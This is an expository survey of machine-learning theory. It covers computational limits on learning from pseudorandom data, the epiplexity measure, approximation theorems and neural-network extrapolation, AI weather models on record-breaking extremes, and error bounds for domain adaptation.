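A pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small random seed into a much longer string of bits. No polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) can distinguish the string from coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. Equivalently, no such algorithm can predict the next bit noticeably better than chance. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a commonly used generator that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key.

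Suppose the key has 128 bits, and the label of each number is the first bit of its encrypted form. The learner knows the method of encryption but not the key. There are 2^128 possible rules, one of which is always right, so by the papaya formula, again with ε = 5% and δ = 1%, 1,867 examples are enough. Statistically, this is an easy problem. But if the encryption is good, no method of finding the key is much faster than trying every key, which would take about 10^19 years at a trillion keys per second. Until the learner finds the key, it gets about half of all new labels wrong.

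This happens without any distribution shift. It also shows that the preference for simple rules that Goldblum and colleagues found in neural networks is of limited use when a short rule is hard to find. The labels have a very short description, but they are indistinguishable from noise to a network trained on them.

The argument assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist. Their existence would imply that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that a computer can check but not find in polynomial time.

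Many other hardness results relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. The hypothesis states that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Results that assumed the hypothesis, or its stronger version SETH, no longer have that support, although the problems they concern may still be hard.

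The refutation does not undermine the argument from pseudorandom generators, because one-way functions only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms, and a running time of 2^o(n) can still grow faster than any polynomial, as 2^√n does. As Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, the refutation does not establish that P equals NP. It also has no immediate practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes any input a computer could store.

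Computation can be an obstacle even for someone who knows exactly how the evidence was produced. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers a regulator who sees the result of a drug safety test and understands the whole process behind it, from trial design to laboratory procedure. The regulator still has to work out how likely that result would be if the drug were safe and if it were not. Liu proves that no polynomial-time method makes the best choice for every such process, unless one action is best whether or not the drug is safe. The proof assumes that P differs from PP, a class of problems that includes deciding whether most assignments satisfy a Boolean formula. That assumption holds if P differs from NP.

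Accepting an approximate answer does not help much. Suppose there are two possible states of the world and two actions, one suited to each state. An action pays 1 in the state it suits and 0.4 in the other. Always taking the same action guarantees at least 40% of the best achievable expected payoff after any signal. If P differs from NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than 40% after every signal, even with only two possible signals.

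Good average performance is easier to achieve. If the number of possible signals is not too large, the regulator can simulate the process many times and count how often each signal occurs in each state. Liu shows that this comes close to the best average payoff. But in his hardness proof, the difficult signal can be so rare that simulations would almost never produce it. An error on that signal would barely lower the average payoff unless the signal became common in use.

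### Epiplexity

A pseudorandom generator follows a short rule, but a learner with limited computing time cannot learn anything from its output. Such a learner can find patterns in other data and perhaps reuse them elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity, as a measure of how much structure such a learner can extract from data.

Let X be a random dataset and T a limit on running time. A program M that runs within time T assigns a probability M(x) to each possible dataset x. Describing x with M takes |M| bits for the program and log2(1/M(x)) bits for the data. Let M* be the program with the smallest expected total, |M| + E[log2(1/M(X))]. Its length |M*| is the epiplexity of the data, and the remaining E[log2(1/M*(X))] is the time-bounded entropy, the part that stays unpredictable within time T.

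A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. A million coin tosses have about a million bits of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program is a short one that assigns every string the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that, when computation is limited to polynomial time, the output of a pseudorandom generator also has nearly maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, even though its ordinary entropy, which ignores computing time, is no more than the length of the seed.

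They also prove that if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length. For a million bits, this lower bound is only about 20 bits, up to a constant factor, so the theorem does not show that any dataset contains a large amount of learnable structure. The evidence that some datasets do comes from experiments.

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. They record the network's loss on each new token just before training on it, then subtract the final network's loss on the same token. The sum of these differences is the area between the loss curve and its final level. For example, if the loss falls steadily from 5 bits to 3 over a million tokens, the estimate is a million bits. If it drops to 3 within the first thousand tokens and stays there, the estimate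 is about a thousand bits. If it never falls, the estimate is zero.

This method is convenient but not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another. In a stricter method, a second network learns from samples that the first one generates, and the researchers count the bits needed to specify those samples. The stricter method takes 2 to 10 times as long. The first method's estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

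The researchers tested both the stricter idea and the simple one on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells in which one of 256 possible rules determines each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps, using datasets generated by three almost identical programs, one for each of rules 15, 30 and 54. The models soon predicted rule 15 perfectly and made no progress on rule 30, so both datasets had little epiplexity. The loss on rule 54 kept falling slowly, and that dataset had high epiplexity.

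Another experiment with rule 54 shows how a computing limit affects what a model learns. With little computing, the best models predicted the final row directly, probably by learning about recurring patterns such as gliders, which move along the row and collide. With more than a certain amount of computing, a model that worked out the intermediate rows did better, and epiplexity fell abruptly, probably because this model had learned the short exact rule, which is right for every starting row. Knowledge about gliders might fail on rows unlike those in training, though Finzi and colleagues did not test this.

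The researchers did test transfer in chess. They trained one model on game records that listed the moves and then the final position, and another on the same games with the final position first. Reconstructing moves from a final position is harder, and the second model had a higher loss and higher epiplexity. They then trained both models further on two other tasks. The models did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles, but the second was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much.

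Finzi and colleagues also compared kinds of data, using models of up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. Web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images. Over 99% of the information in the images had no structure that the models could learn. This ranking fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of other tasks than training on images. But text and images differ in many other ways, and Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee better results on any particular task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has learned, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task.

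Su, Potapczynski and colleagues tested the link between epiplexity and transfer more directly in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (August 2026). They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five large text collections: scientific papers, medical papers, computer code, Wikipedia and general web pages. They then tested the models on seven sets of questions and language exercises that the models had not been trained for. The correlation between epiplexity and average accuracy was 0.88 (p = 0.05), which is weak evidence because there were only five collections. Many of the tasks also test everyday knowledge and ordinary English, so some collections may have helped because of their subject matter rather than their epiplexity.

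Su and colleagues also built EpiSelect, a method that chooses data during training. It forecasts how the loss on each source will fall and draws more text from the sources with the largest predicted gain in epiplexity. They compared it with ordinary sampling and with ADO, an earlier method that also forecasts loss. They trained every model on 15 billion tokens from a collection of 30 sources. The table gives average accuracy on ten sets of tasks over three runs.

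| Model size | Ordinary sampling | ADO | EpiSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The gain over ordinary sampling is about one percentage point. The gain over ADO is half a point for the larger model and negligible for the smaller one.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues rewarded a text generator for producing data that raised the epiplexity of a second model's training set. After further training on standard language tasks, the second model scored 76.7 on average, against 73.9 for a model without the generated text. Text from a generator without this reward brought the score to 76.0, and they consider the differences between generators small compared with the variation between runs. When both models started from random weights instead of pretrained ones, the method made essentially no difference.

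## Approximation theorems and extrapolation beyond the data (from 1989)

Approximation error depends on the hypothesis class, so more data and computing time do not reduce it. In 1989, theorists showed that large enough neural networks can make this error arbitrarily small for any continuous rule, but only for inputs inside a fixed, bounded region. Outside that region, a network's output depends on its architecture, its training and the form of its inputs.

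### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer computes

g(x) = a_1 σ(w_1·x + b_1) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N),

where x is a list of d numbers, N is the number of hidden units and σ is a fixed activation function. George Cybenko's theorem of 1989 covers any continuous σ that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar result the same year. Take any compact set K of inputs (one that is closed and bounded, such as all images with pixel values between 0 and 1), any continuous function f on K, and any tolerance ε above 0. Then there are a number N and a set of weights for which |g(x) − f(x)| < ε at every x in K.

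The network size N is chosen after K, f and ε and may depend on all three, so no single size is enough for every function. Inside K, the guarantee holds at every input, which makes it stronger than a low risk under P. The guaranteed network would do well under any Q whose inputs lie in K and whose labels still follow f. But the theorem only establishes that this network exists. Training uses the values of f at a finite sample of points, and many worse networks fit the same points.

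There is no guarantee outside K. No network of Cybenko's type can stay within 0.9 of sin(x) for every x. As x increases, each hidden unit's output approaches a constant, so the network's output does too, while sin(x) keeps oscillating between −1 and 1.

Later theorems extended the result to almost every activation function, including the popular ReLU, which returns t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. With three ReLU units, for example, one can build

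g(x) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2).

This equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and joins those points with straight lines. Between 0 and 3, its error is at most 0.25. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that a straight piece of width h that meets a curve f at both ends can miss it by up to about h² max|f''|/8. Pieces a tenth as wide therefore give an error a hundred times smaller.

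Trained networks do not reach the best possible error. In one experiment by Rocha and colleagues, their errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times the minimum possible for the number of straight pieces they used. In another, a network with twelve hidden units learned x² from 5 points and then from 150. Its error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly helped it put the bends in better places.

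The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d. An error of ε requires pieces about √ε wide along every axis, or about ε^(−d/2) pieces in total. For ε = 0.01, that is about 10 pieces for one input, 10^10 for ten and 10^100 for a hundred.

Andrew Barron showed in 1993 that some functions avoid this growth. A Fourier transform describes a function as a sum of waves. Let C be the total of the waves' amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency. If C is finite, then for any probability distribution on a ball of radius r there is a network with N sigmoid units whose mean squared error is at most (2rC)²/N. The number of inputs, d, affects this bound only through C. For the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), C is at most √d, so the number of units needed for a given error and radius grows no faster than d. For other functions, C grows exponentially with d, and the bound no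 longer rules out exponential growth in the number of units. Barron's bound limits the average error under one distribution, and a different distribution may need a different network.

### A polynomial that passes for a sine

The polynomial

T(x) = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

is the degree-9 Taylor approximation to sin(x). Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than about 0.007. At 2π, where the sine is 0, T is about 11.9. At 3π, where the sine is 0 again, T is about 796.

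Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, give a limit on how well data from inside a window can distinguish two such rules. Suppose a learner has n examples, with inputs drawn at random from the window and normally distributed label noise with standard deviation s. Let D be the root-mean-square difference between the two rules on the window. Then any test that guesses which rule produced the data is right with probability at most Φ(√n D/(2s)) under at least one of the rules, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The limit applies to cross-validation and comparisons of held-out loss, since both are tests of this kind.

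If the inputs are spread evenly between −π and π, D is about 0.00145 for the sine and T. With noise of 0.1, the limit is 53% for 100 examples, little better than a coin toss, and 77% for 10,000. Reaching 95% reliability takes about 51,000 examples. Outside the window, one measurement at 3π/2 gives a 99.7% chance of picking the right rule, because the sine and T differ by 0.56 there.

Enough data inside the window will distinguish this pair, but some pairs agree everywhere in the window. For example, a rule that equals sin(x) up to π and then follows another curve fits every point there perfectly, just as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far.

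Aguilar and colleagues also tested how several methods extrapolate from noiseless data between −π and π. The table shows each method's error between π and 3π, as a percentage of the average size of the true values. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 100%. TabPFN and TimesFM are pretrained models for tables and time series, respectively, and SINDy searches for a formula with few terms.

| Method | Data from the sine, error against the sine | Data from T, error against T |
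|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 155.9% | 100.5% |
| TabPFN | 226.2% | 101.0% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 99.8% |
| SINDy | over 9,999% | 0.0% |

TimesFM continued both curves roughly as a sine. SINDy recovered the polynomial exactly but failed on the sine. The ordinary network levelled off and matched neither curve. Since the data had no noise, the two curves could in principle be told apart, so these differences come from each method's inductive bias.

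The researchers then replaced the input x with the pair (sin x, cos x). The network's error on the sine fell from 155.9% to 0.3%, and TabPFN's fell from 226.2% to 0.1% with no change to its weights. The network's error inside the window was 0.3% with either input. Because x and x + 2π have the same sine and cosine, every test input now matches a point from the training window. But the researchers could choose this pair because they knew the answer was periodic. If the true curve had been T, the same predictions would have been wrong by 99.8%.

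Extrapolating well requires a suitable model as well as a good choice of inputs. In another test, the target was y = x², with training inputs between 1 and 2 and test inputs between 2 and 10. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns this curve into a straight line. With these logarithms, linear regression had an error of 3.2%, while TabPFN had an error of 85.4% because its predictions stayed within the range of values seen in training.

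### Straight lines far from the data

The three-unit network that approximates x² shows how ReLU networks extrapolate. Beyond x = 2 all its units are active, so its slope stays at 5. At x = 10 it gives 44 instead of 100, and at x = 100 it gives 494 instead of 10,000. Any ReLU network has a finite number of units and thus a finite number of linear pieces, so along any ray from the origin its output eventually follows a straight line.

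This argument does not establish how soon the line begins. Keyulu Xu and colleagues studied this question for very wide two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). They proved that such networks converge to linear functions along every direction away from the origin. If the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction, the network also learns it correctly outside the data. Kim (2025) proved an exception in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*: when the data are very far from the origin, predictions near the origin follow a quadratic curve.

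A classifier that extrapolates linearly can become overconfident far from its training data. A network usually converts its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends on the differences between scores. If the scores are linear, those differences grow in proportion to distance. Suppose one of two classes scores 0.5 higher than the other at distance 1, and the gap grows by 0.5 with each further unit of distance. The network then gives the leading class a probability of 62% at distance 1, 99.3% at distance 10 and over 99.99% at distance 20, although it has no data at any of these distances.

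Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that these networks become highly confident as inputs move far from the data in almost any direction, unless two classes have scores with exactly the same slopes. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only makes it appear farther from the data. Networks built from radial basis functions, whose units respond only near stored examples, instead give every class nearly equal probability far from the data. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Networks can still be overconfident on unfamiliar images.

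Layer normalisation, a standard component of many modern networks, rescales the values in a layer to a fixed mean and spread, so making an input ten times larger has little effect on later layers. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies the expected output of infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, averaged over the random initial weights. Without layer normalisation, this output grows without limit for some training sets. A single normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set and every input.

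That could matter for a robot arm whose controller receives an unusually bright camera image and must not respond with an extreme voltage. But a bounded answer can still be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks on a sine, a straight line and a parabola. The ordinary ReLU networks continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off, which is wrong for the straight line. The guarantee also depends on how training works, because the researchers showed that some normalised networks fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs.

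Rocha and colleagues argue from such cases that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its representation has the same structure as the mechanism that produced the data. A ReLU network can continue a straight line because it is made of straight pieces, but it cannot continue a parabola. This criterion applies to each output separately, so an output is limited by every fitted component used to compute it. In one of their tests, a model that had recovered the exact rule could use the training data to determine the answers to 56.3% of distant queries. Ensembles of neural networks gave wrong answers to those same queries with high confidence.

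The criterion explains the sine experiments well, but "only if" is too strong unless generalising means being exactly right. TimesFM does not contain the sine formula, yet its error on the sine was 8.9%, which may be good enough for many purposes. A user also cannot check the criterion from training data alone. In the successful designs that Rocha and colleagues review, people supplied the right structure in advance.

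### What counts as outside the data

Extrapolation means predicting outside the region where the data lie, but that region can be defined in several ways. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun argued in 2021 that, in more than about 100 dimensions, a new point almost never lies in the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points. If the region is defined as the convex hull, nearly every prediction by an image classifier is an extrapolation.

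For example, suppose each input consists of 3,000 independent numbers, and a new input comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 inputs in the training set. Each number in the new input has a 2/1001 chance, or about 0.2%, of being higher or lower than all the corresponding numbers in the training set. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 3,000 numbers is about 99.8%, and one is enough to put the new input outside the convex hull of the training set.

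The convex hull is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail. The i.i.d. guarantees of learning theory hold for test points drawn from P whether or not they lie inside the hull. And if the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and between 9 and 10, the point 5 is inside the hull but far from any of the data. Xu and colleagues instead use the support of P, which handles both cases correctly.

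Even the support of the training data depends on how one describes the inputs. The number 2π is outside the interval from −π to π, but it is the same point on the circle as 0. Generalization depends, much as in Aaronson and colleagues' sparsity theorem, on whether the training data cover the combinations of features that determine the correct answer. An experiment on tropical cyclones shows how much the choice of features matters.

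### Storms missing from the training data

FourCastNet is a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, and makes longer forecasts by applying itself repeatedly to its own output. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained it on five versions of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model. All five covered 1979 to 2015:

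- the full dataset;
- a set without any moment when sea-level pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data;
- a control set of the same size that kept those cyclones and lost other moments at random;
- a set without strong cyclones in the western Pacific only;
- a set without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only.

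They trained five networks on each version from different random starting weights, 25 in all. They tested the networks on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with central pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each network made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions.

The networks trained on the full and control data forecast these storms fairly well, though they tended to underestimate their strength. The networks trained without strong cyclones anywhere did not forecast them well. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all their forecasts had the storm weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa throughout the five days, while almost every forecast from the other two groups reached 970 hPa or lower. When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in the reduced training set, the networks trained on that set predicted that it would weaken.

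Standard accuracy scores did not reveal the problem. Networks trained with and without strong cyclones were about equally accurate on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong ones. Rare cases barely affected the average, as with the children's speech in the first section.

The reduced training set still contained storms outside the tropics with pressures well below 988 hPa. Temperature contrasts between air masses drive those storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, and the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two. The training set therefore had no examples of such low pressures combined with the winds of a tropical cyclone.

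Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. Networks trained without one basin's strong cyclones still predicted intensification for every storm tested there, and for many they forecast pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, the networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on the full data. They did worse on the other 10, perhaps because they had trained on fewer strong storms.

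Sun and colleagues checked the forecasts against one physical law, the balance between wind and pressure around a storm's centre. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts did not satisfy this balance, whether or not the network had trained on strong cyclones, so even the successful networks may not have learned the physics of cyclones. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of event, but its controls make the result more convincing than a collection of failed forecasts would be.

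A flood in Dubai in April 2024 fits the same pattern. Rainfall averaged over a 100-by-100-kilometre square reached 60 millimetres in twelve hours, almost double the regional maximum of 33 in the training data. Five days ahead, the AI model GraphCast forecast 55 millimetres, while another model, FuXi, forecast less than 33. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that the training data included many similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. They suggest that GraphCast learned from those storms, which they call translocation, and they found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai. Proving that it learned from the storms elsewhere would require retraining it without them, which they considered too expensive.

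In April 2026, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues reported a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. They used data from 1979 to 2017 to set the record for each place and calendar month, then found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020. Most of the AI models they tested were more accurate overall than HRES, the leading physics-based forecast, but HRES was better on records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, which Zhang and colleagues took as strong evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

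Two studies from October 2026 dispute this interpretation. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' test learned to minimise squared error, so they estimate the average of all possible outcomes. If the best possible forecast for certain days is a normal distribution with a mean of 36°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the local record is 40°C, about 2.3% of those days will break the record. A perfect forecast of the mean is 36°C on all of them, so on record days it is too low by 4°C plus the margin by which the record is broken. Errors that grow with the margin therefore do not prove that a model cannot extrapolate, as Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record*. HRES simulates a single possible future, and its forecasts do not shrink towards the mean in this way.

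A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two AI ensembles with the leading physics-based one on heat in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% and 11% to 21% for the two AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to similar levels, but the AI ensembles still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms.

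Van Velthoven and colleagues compared forecasts from four AI ensembles with those from the physics-based one, up to ten days ahead. The AI ensembles did better on heat and cold records in nearly every comparison, and their advantage on heat increased for records broken by wider margins. This was partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme heat too often. For wind, the AI ensembles' advantage shrank as the margins and forecast lengths grew. Changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the rankings of the older, single-forecast models.

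These results weaken the case that AI forecasts generally fail on records, but they do not contradict the cyclone experiment. Smoothing towards the mean cannot explain the failure in that experiment, because the control networks learned with the same method and did forecast strong storms. The records in the later studies are also local. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, notes that an event unprecedented in one place may have precedents elsewhere in a global training set. A July temperature that would be a record in northern England may be ordinary in Spain, whereas the reduced cyclone set had no tropical storm of comparable strength anywhere. A similar test for heat would mean removing every comparable heatwave worldwide and retraining the models. Each of the 25 FourCastNet networks took about a week to train on four graphics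 processors, and Sun and colleagues chose that model partly because newer ones were much more expensive to train.

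## Error bounds and impossibility theorems for shifted data (from 2000)

Retraining a weather model without its strongest storms measures the error caused by one particular gap in the data. Users would often prefer to know a limit on a model's error before they deploy it. Theorists have looked for such limits in a setting called unsupervised domain adaptation, where the learner has labelled examples from P but only unlabelled inputs from Q. For example, a hospital may have thousands of new scans but no diagnoses for them yet.

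### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but P(y | x) does not. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed a correction for this case, which gives each training example the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

where p and q are the probabilities (or densities) of the input x under P and Q. Averaging the weighted loss over P gives the same result as averaging the ordinary loss over Q, because p(x) × w(x) = q(x).

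In the telephone example from the first section, children's share of the calls rises from 10% to 50%. A child's call gets the weight 0.5/0.1 = 5, and an adult's gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.556. The weighted error on the old calls is 0.9 × 0.556 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 30% = 16%, which equals the error rate on the new mix.

The weights can also change which rule the learner picks. Suppose the true rule is y = x², the learner can only fit straight lines, P is uniform between 0 and 2, and Q is uniform between 1 and 2. With plenty of data, ordinary least squares gives the line 2x − 2/3, which has a mean squared error of 0.089 on Q. Weighted least squares gives 3x − 13/6, with an error of 0.006. If the class included parabolas, both methods would give x², and the weights would only discard the half of the data below 1. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, credits Shimodaira with the observation that a learner whose class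 contains the true rule needs no weights.

Importance weighting requires Q's support to lie inside P's. Where p(x) is 0 and q(x) is not, computing the weight means dividing by zero, and there are no training examples to weight. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson and colleagues, 2019) describes this situation as typical of many high-dimensional problems.

Even when the supports match, a few examples can have almost all the weight. A common measure is the effective sample size, n divided by the average of w² under P. Let P be a standard normal distribution and Q the same distribution shifted right by 3. Then w(x) = exp(3x − 4.5), the average of w² is exp(9), or about 8,100, and the effective sample size of 100,000 training examples is about 12. About 16% of cases under Q are above 4, but only about three of the 100,000 training examples are, and each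 of those has a weight of more than 1,800.

For a shift of s, the average of w² is exp(s²), so a shift of 1 leaves an effective sample of about 37,000. With several independent inputs, the squares of the shifts add up. A shift of 0.1 in each of 900 inputs, hard to notice in any one of them, reduces the effective sample as much as a shift of 3 in a single input.

The user also has to estimate the weights. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, estimating p and q separately and then dividing one estimate by the other tends to work poorly, because densities are hard to estimate.

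One simple guarantee needs no weights at all. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, supposes that every input is at least C times as probable under P as under Q. Under covariate shift, no mistake can then be more than 1/C times as frequent under Q, so

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f)/C.

If C is 1/2, a rule with 2% error on P has at most 4% on Q. But if noise keeps every rule's error on P at 10% or more and C is 1/10, the limit is 100%. In the example with the normal curves, w(x) grows without limit, so C is 0 and there is no guarantee. (The factor r in Aaronson and colleagues' theorem on sparse rules is similar, but it concerns only the relevant features.)

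### The Ben-David bound

In 2006, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues published a different kind of bound in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. It compares P and Q only in ways that matter to the hypothesis class. The version below, from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), does not assume covariate shift.

Let h be any rule in the class H, and let h* be the rule in H with the smallest sum of errors on P and Q. That sum is the joint error, λ = R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*). Write D_P(h, h*) for the probability under P that h and h* give different answers, and D_Q(h, h*) for the same probability under Q. The proof has three steps:

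- Whenever h is wrong, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree. So R_Q(h) ≤ R_Q(h*) + D_Q(h, h*).
- Let d/2 be the largest difference between D_P(h, h') and D_Q(h, h') for any two rules h and h' in H. So D_Q(h, h*) ≤ D_P(h, h*) + d/2.
- Whenever h and h* disagree, at least one of them is wrong. So D_P(h, h*) ≤ R_P(h) + R_P(h*).

Putting these together gives

R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + d/2 + λ.

The number d, between 0 and 2, is the divergence detectable using H. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended the idea to other loss functions and called it discrepancy. For the 0-or-1 loss used here, the discrepancy is d/2.

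Suppose papayas on one island have a softness spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a papaya is tasty if its softness is above 5. The class contains every rule of the form "tasty if softer than t", and the learner chooses t = 5.2, which is wrong about 2% of papayas. On a second island, softness is spread evenly between 1 and 11, and papayas above 5 are again the tasty ones. Two threshold rules disagree about the papayas between their thresholds, so d/2 is the largest difference between the islands in the share of papayas that falls in any one interval. That difference is 10%, because the interval from 0 to 1 has 10% of the papayas on the first island and none on the second, and no interval has a larger gap. λ is 0 because the threshold 5 makes no errors on either island. The bound on the learner's error on the second island is therefore 2% + 10% + 0 = 12%, and its true error there is 2%.

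On a third island, softness is spread evenly between 10 and 20. The interval from 0 to 10 contains all of the training island's papayas and none of the third island's, so d/2 is 100% and the bound is 102%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. But every papaya on the third island is tasty, and the learned rule gets all of them right.

The divergence is also the same in both directions, although transfer may work better in one direction than the other. A learner that has tasted papayas of every softness is well prepared for an island where all are nearly ripe, but one that has tasted only nearly ripe papayas isn't well prepared for the full range.

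The bound is useful in practice because one can estimate d without labels from Q. The user mixes equal numbers of inputs from P and Q and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If its error rate is e, the estimate of d is 2(1 − 2e), which is 0 for a classifier that can only guess and 2 for a perfect one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tried this in 2006 on a program that labels each word in a text with its part of speech. They trained the program on the *Wall Street Journal*, tested it on biomedical abstracts and compared three ways of representing the words.

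| Representation | Training loss | Estimated d | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| 200 random combinations of features | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.070 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

Structural correspondence learning describes features by how often they occur alongside features common to both kinds of text. It had a low training loss, a low divergence and the lowest error. With the original features, a linear classifier could tell the two kinds of text apart with an error rate of about 5%, so half the estimated divergence was about 90%, far more than the tagger's actual error of 25.3%. The random combinations made the texts look alike by discarding information that the tagger needed.

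These estimates are not strict bounds. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, and using a worse one underestimates d. The estimates also rely on a limited sample of inputs, and the 2010 version of the bound adds 4√((2V log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) to account for this, where V is the VC dimension of H and m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With V = 10, m = 100,000 and δ = 1%, this term is 20 percentage points.

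The joint error λ is a more basic problem, because it includes h*'s error on Q, which nobody can calculate without labels from Q. Labels from P give only a lower bound on λ, the class's lowest error on P. Enlarging the class can lower λ, but it usually raises d, because a larger class can detect more differences between P and Q.

The 2006 paper assumes that λ is small, and so assumes something about Q's labels. Its justification is that realistic tasks have labelling rules that are similarly simple in both domains. This seems reasonable for parts of speech, since what counts as a noun is the same in both kinds of text.

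### What no algorithm can do

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) showed in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a cleverer algorithm could not manage with fewer assumptions by making better use of the unlabelled inputs. They examined three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence d, and a small joint error λ. The bound above shows that low divergence and low joint error together are enough for successful learning. If either is missing, learning can fail even when covariate shift holds.

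The following example shows why similar inputs are not enough. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 2,000. P draws odd numbers, all labelled 0, and Q draws even numbers. The class again consists of thresholds, but each now gives the answer 1 below t and 0 from t upwards. The counts of odd and even numbers in any interval differ by at most one, so d/2 is at most 0.1%, which means that thresholds in this class barely separate P from Q.

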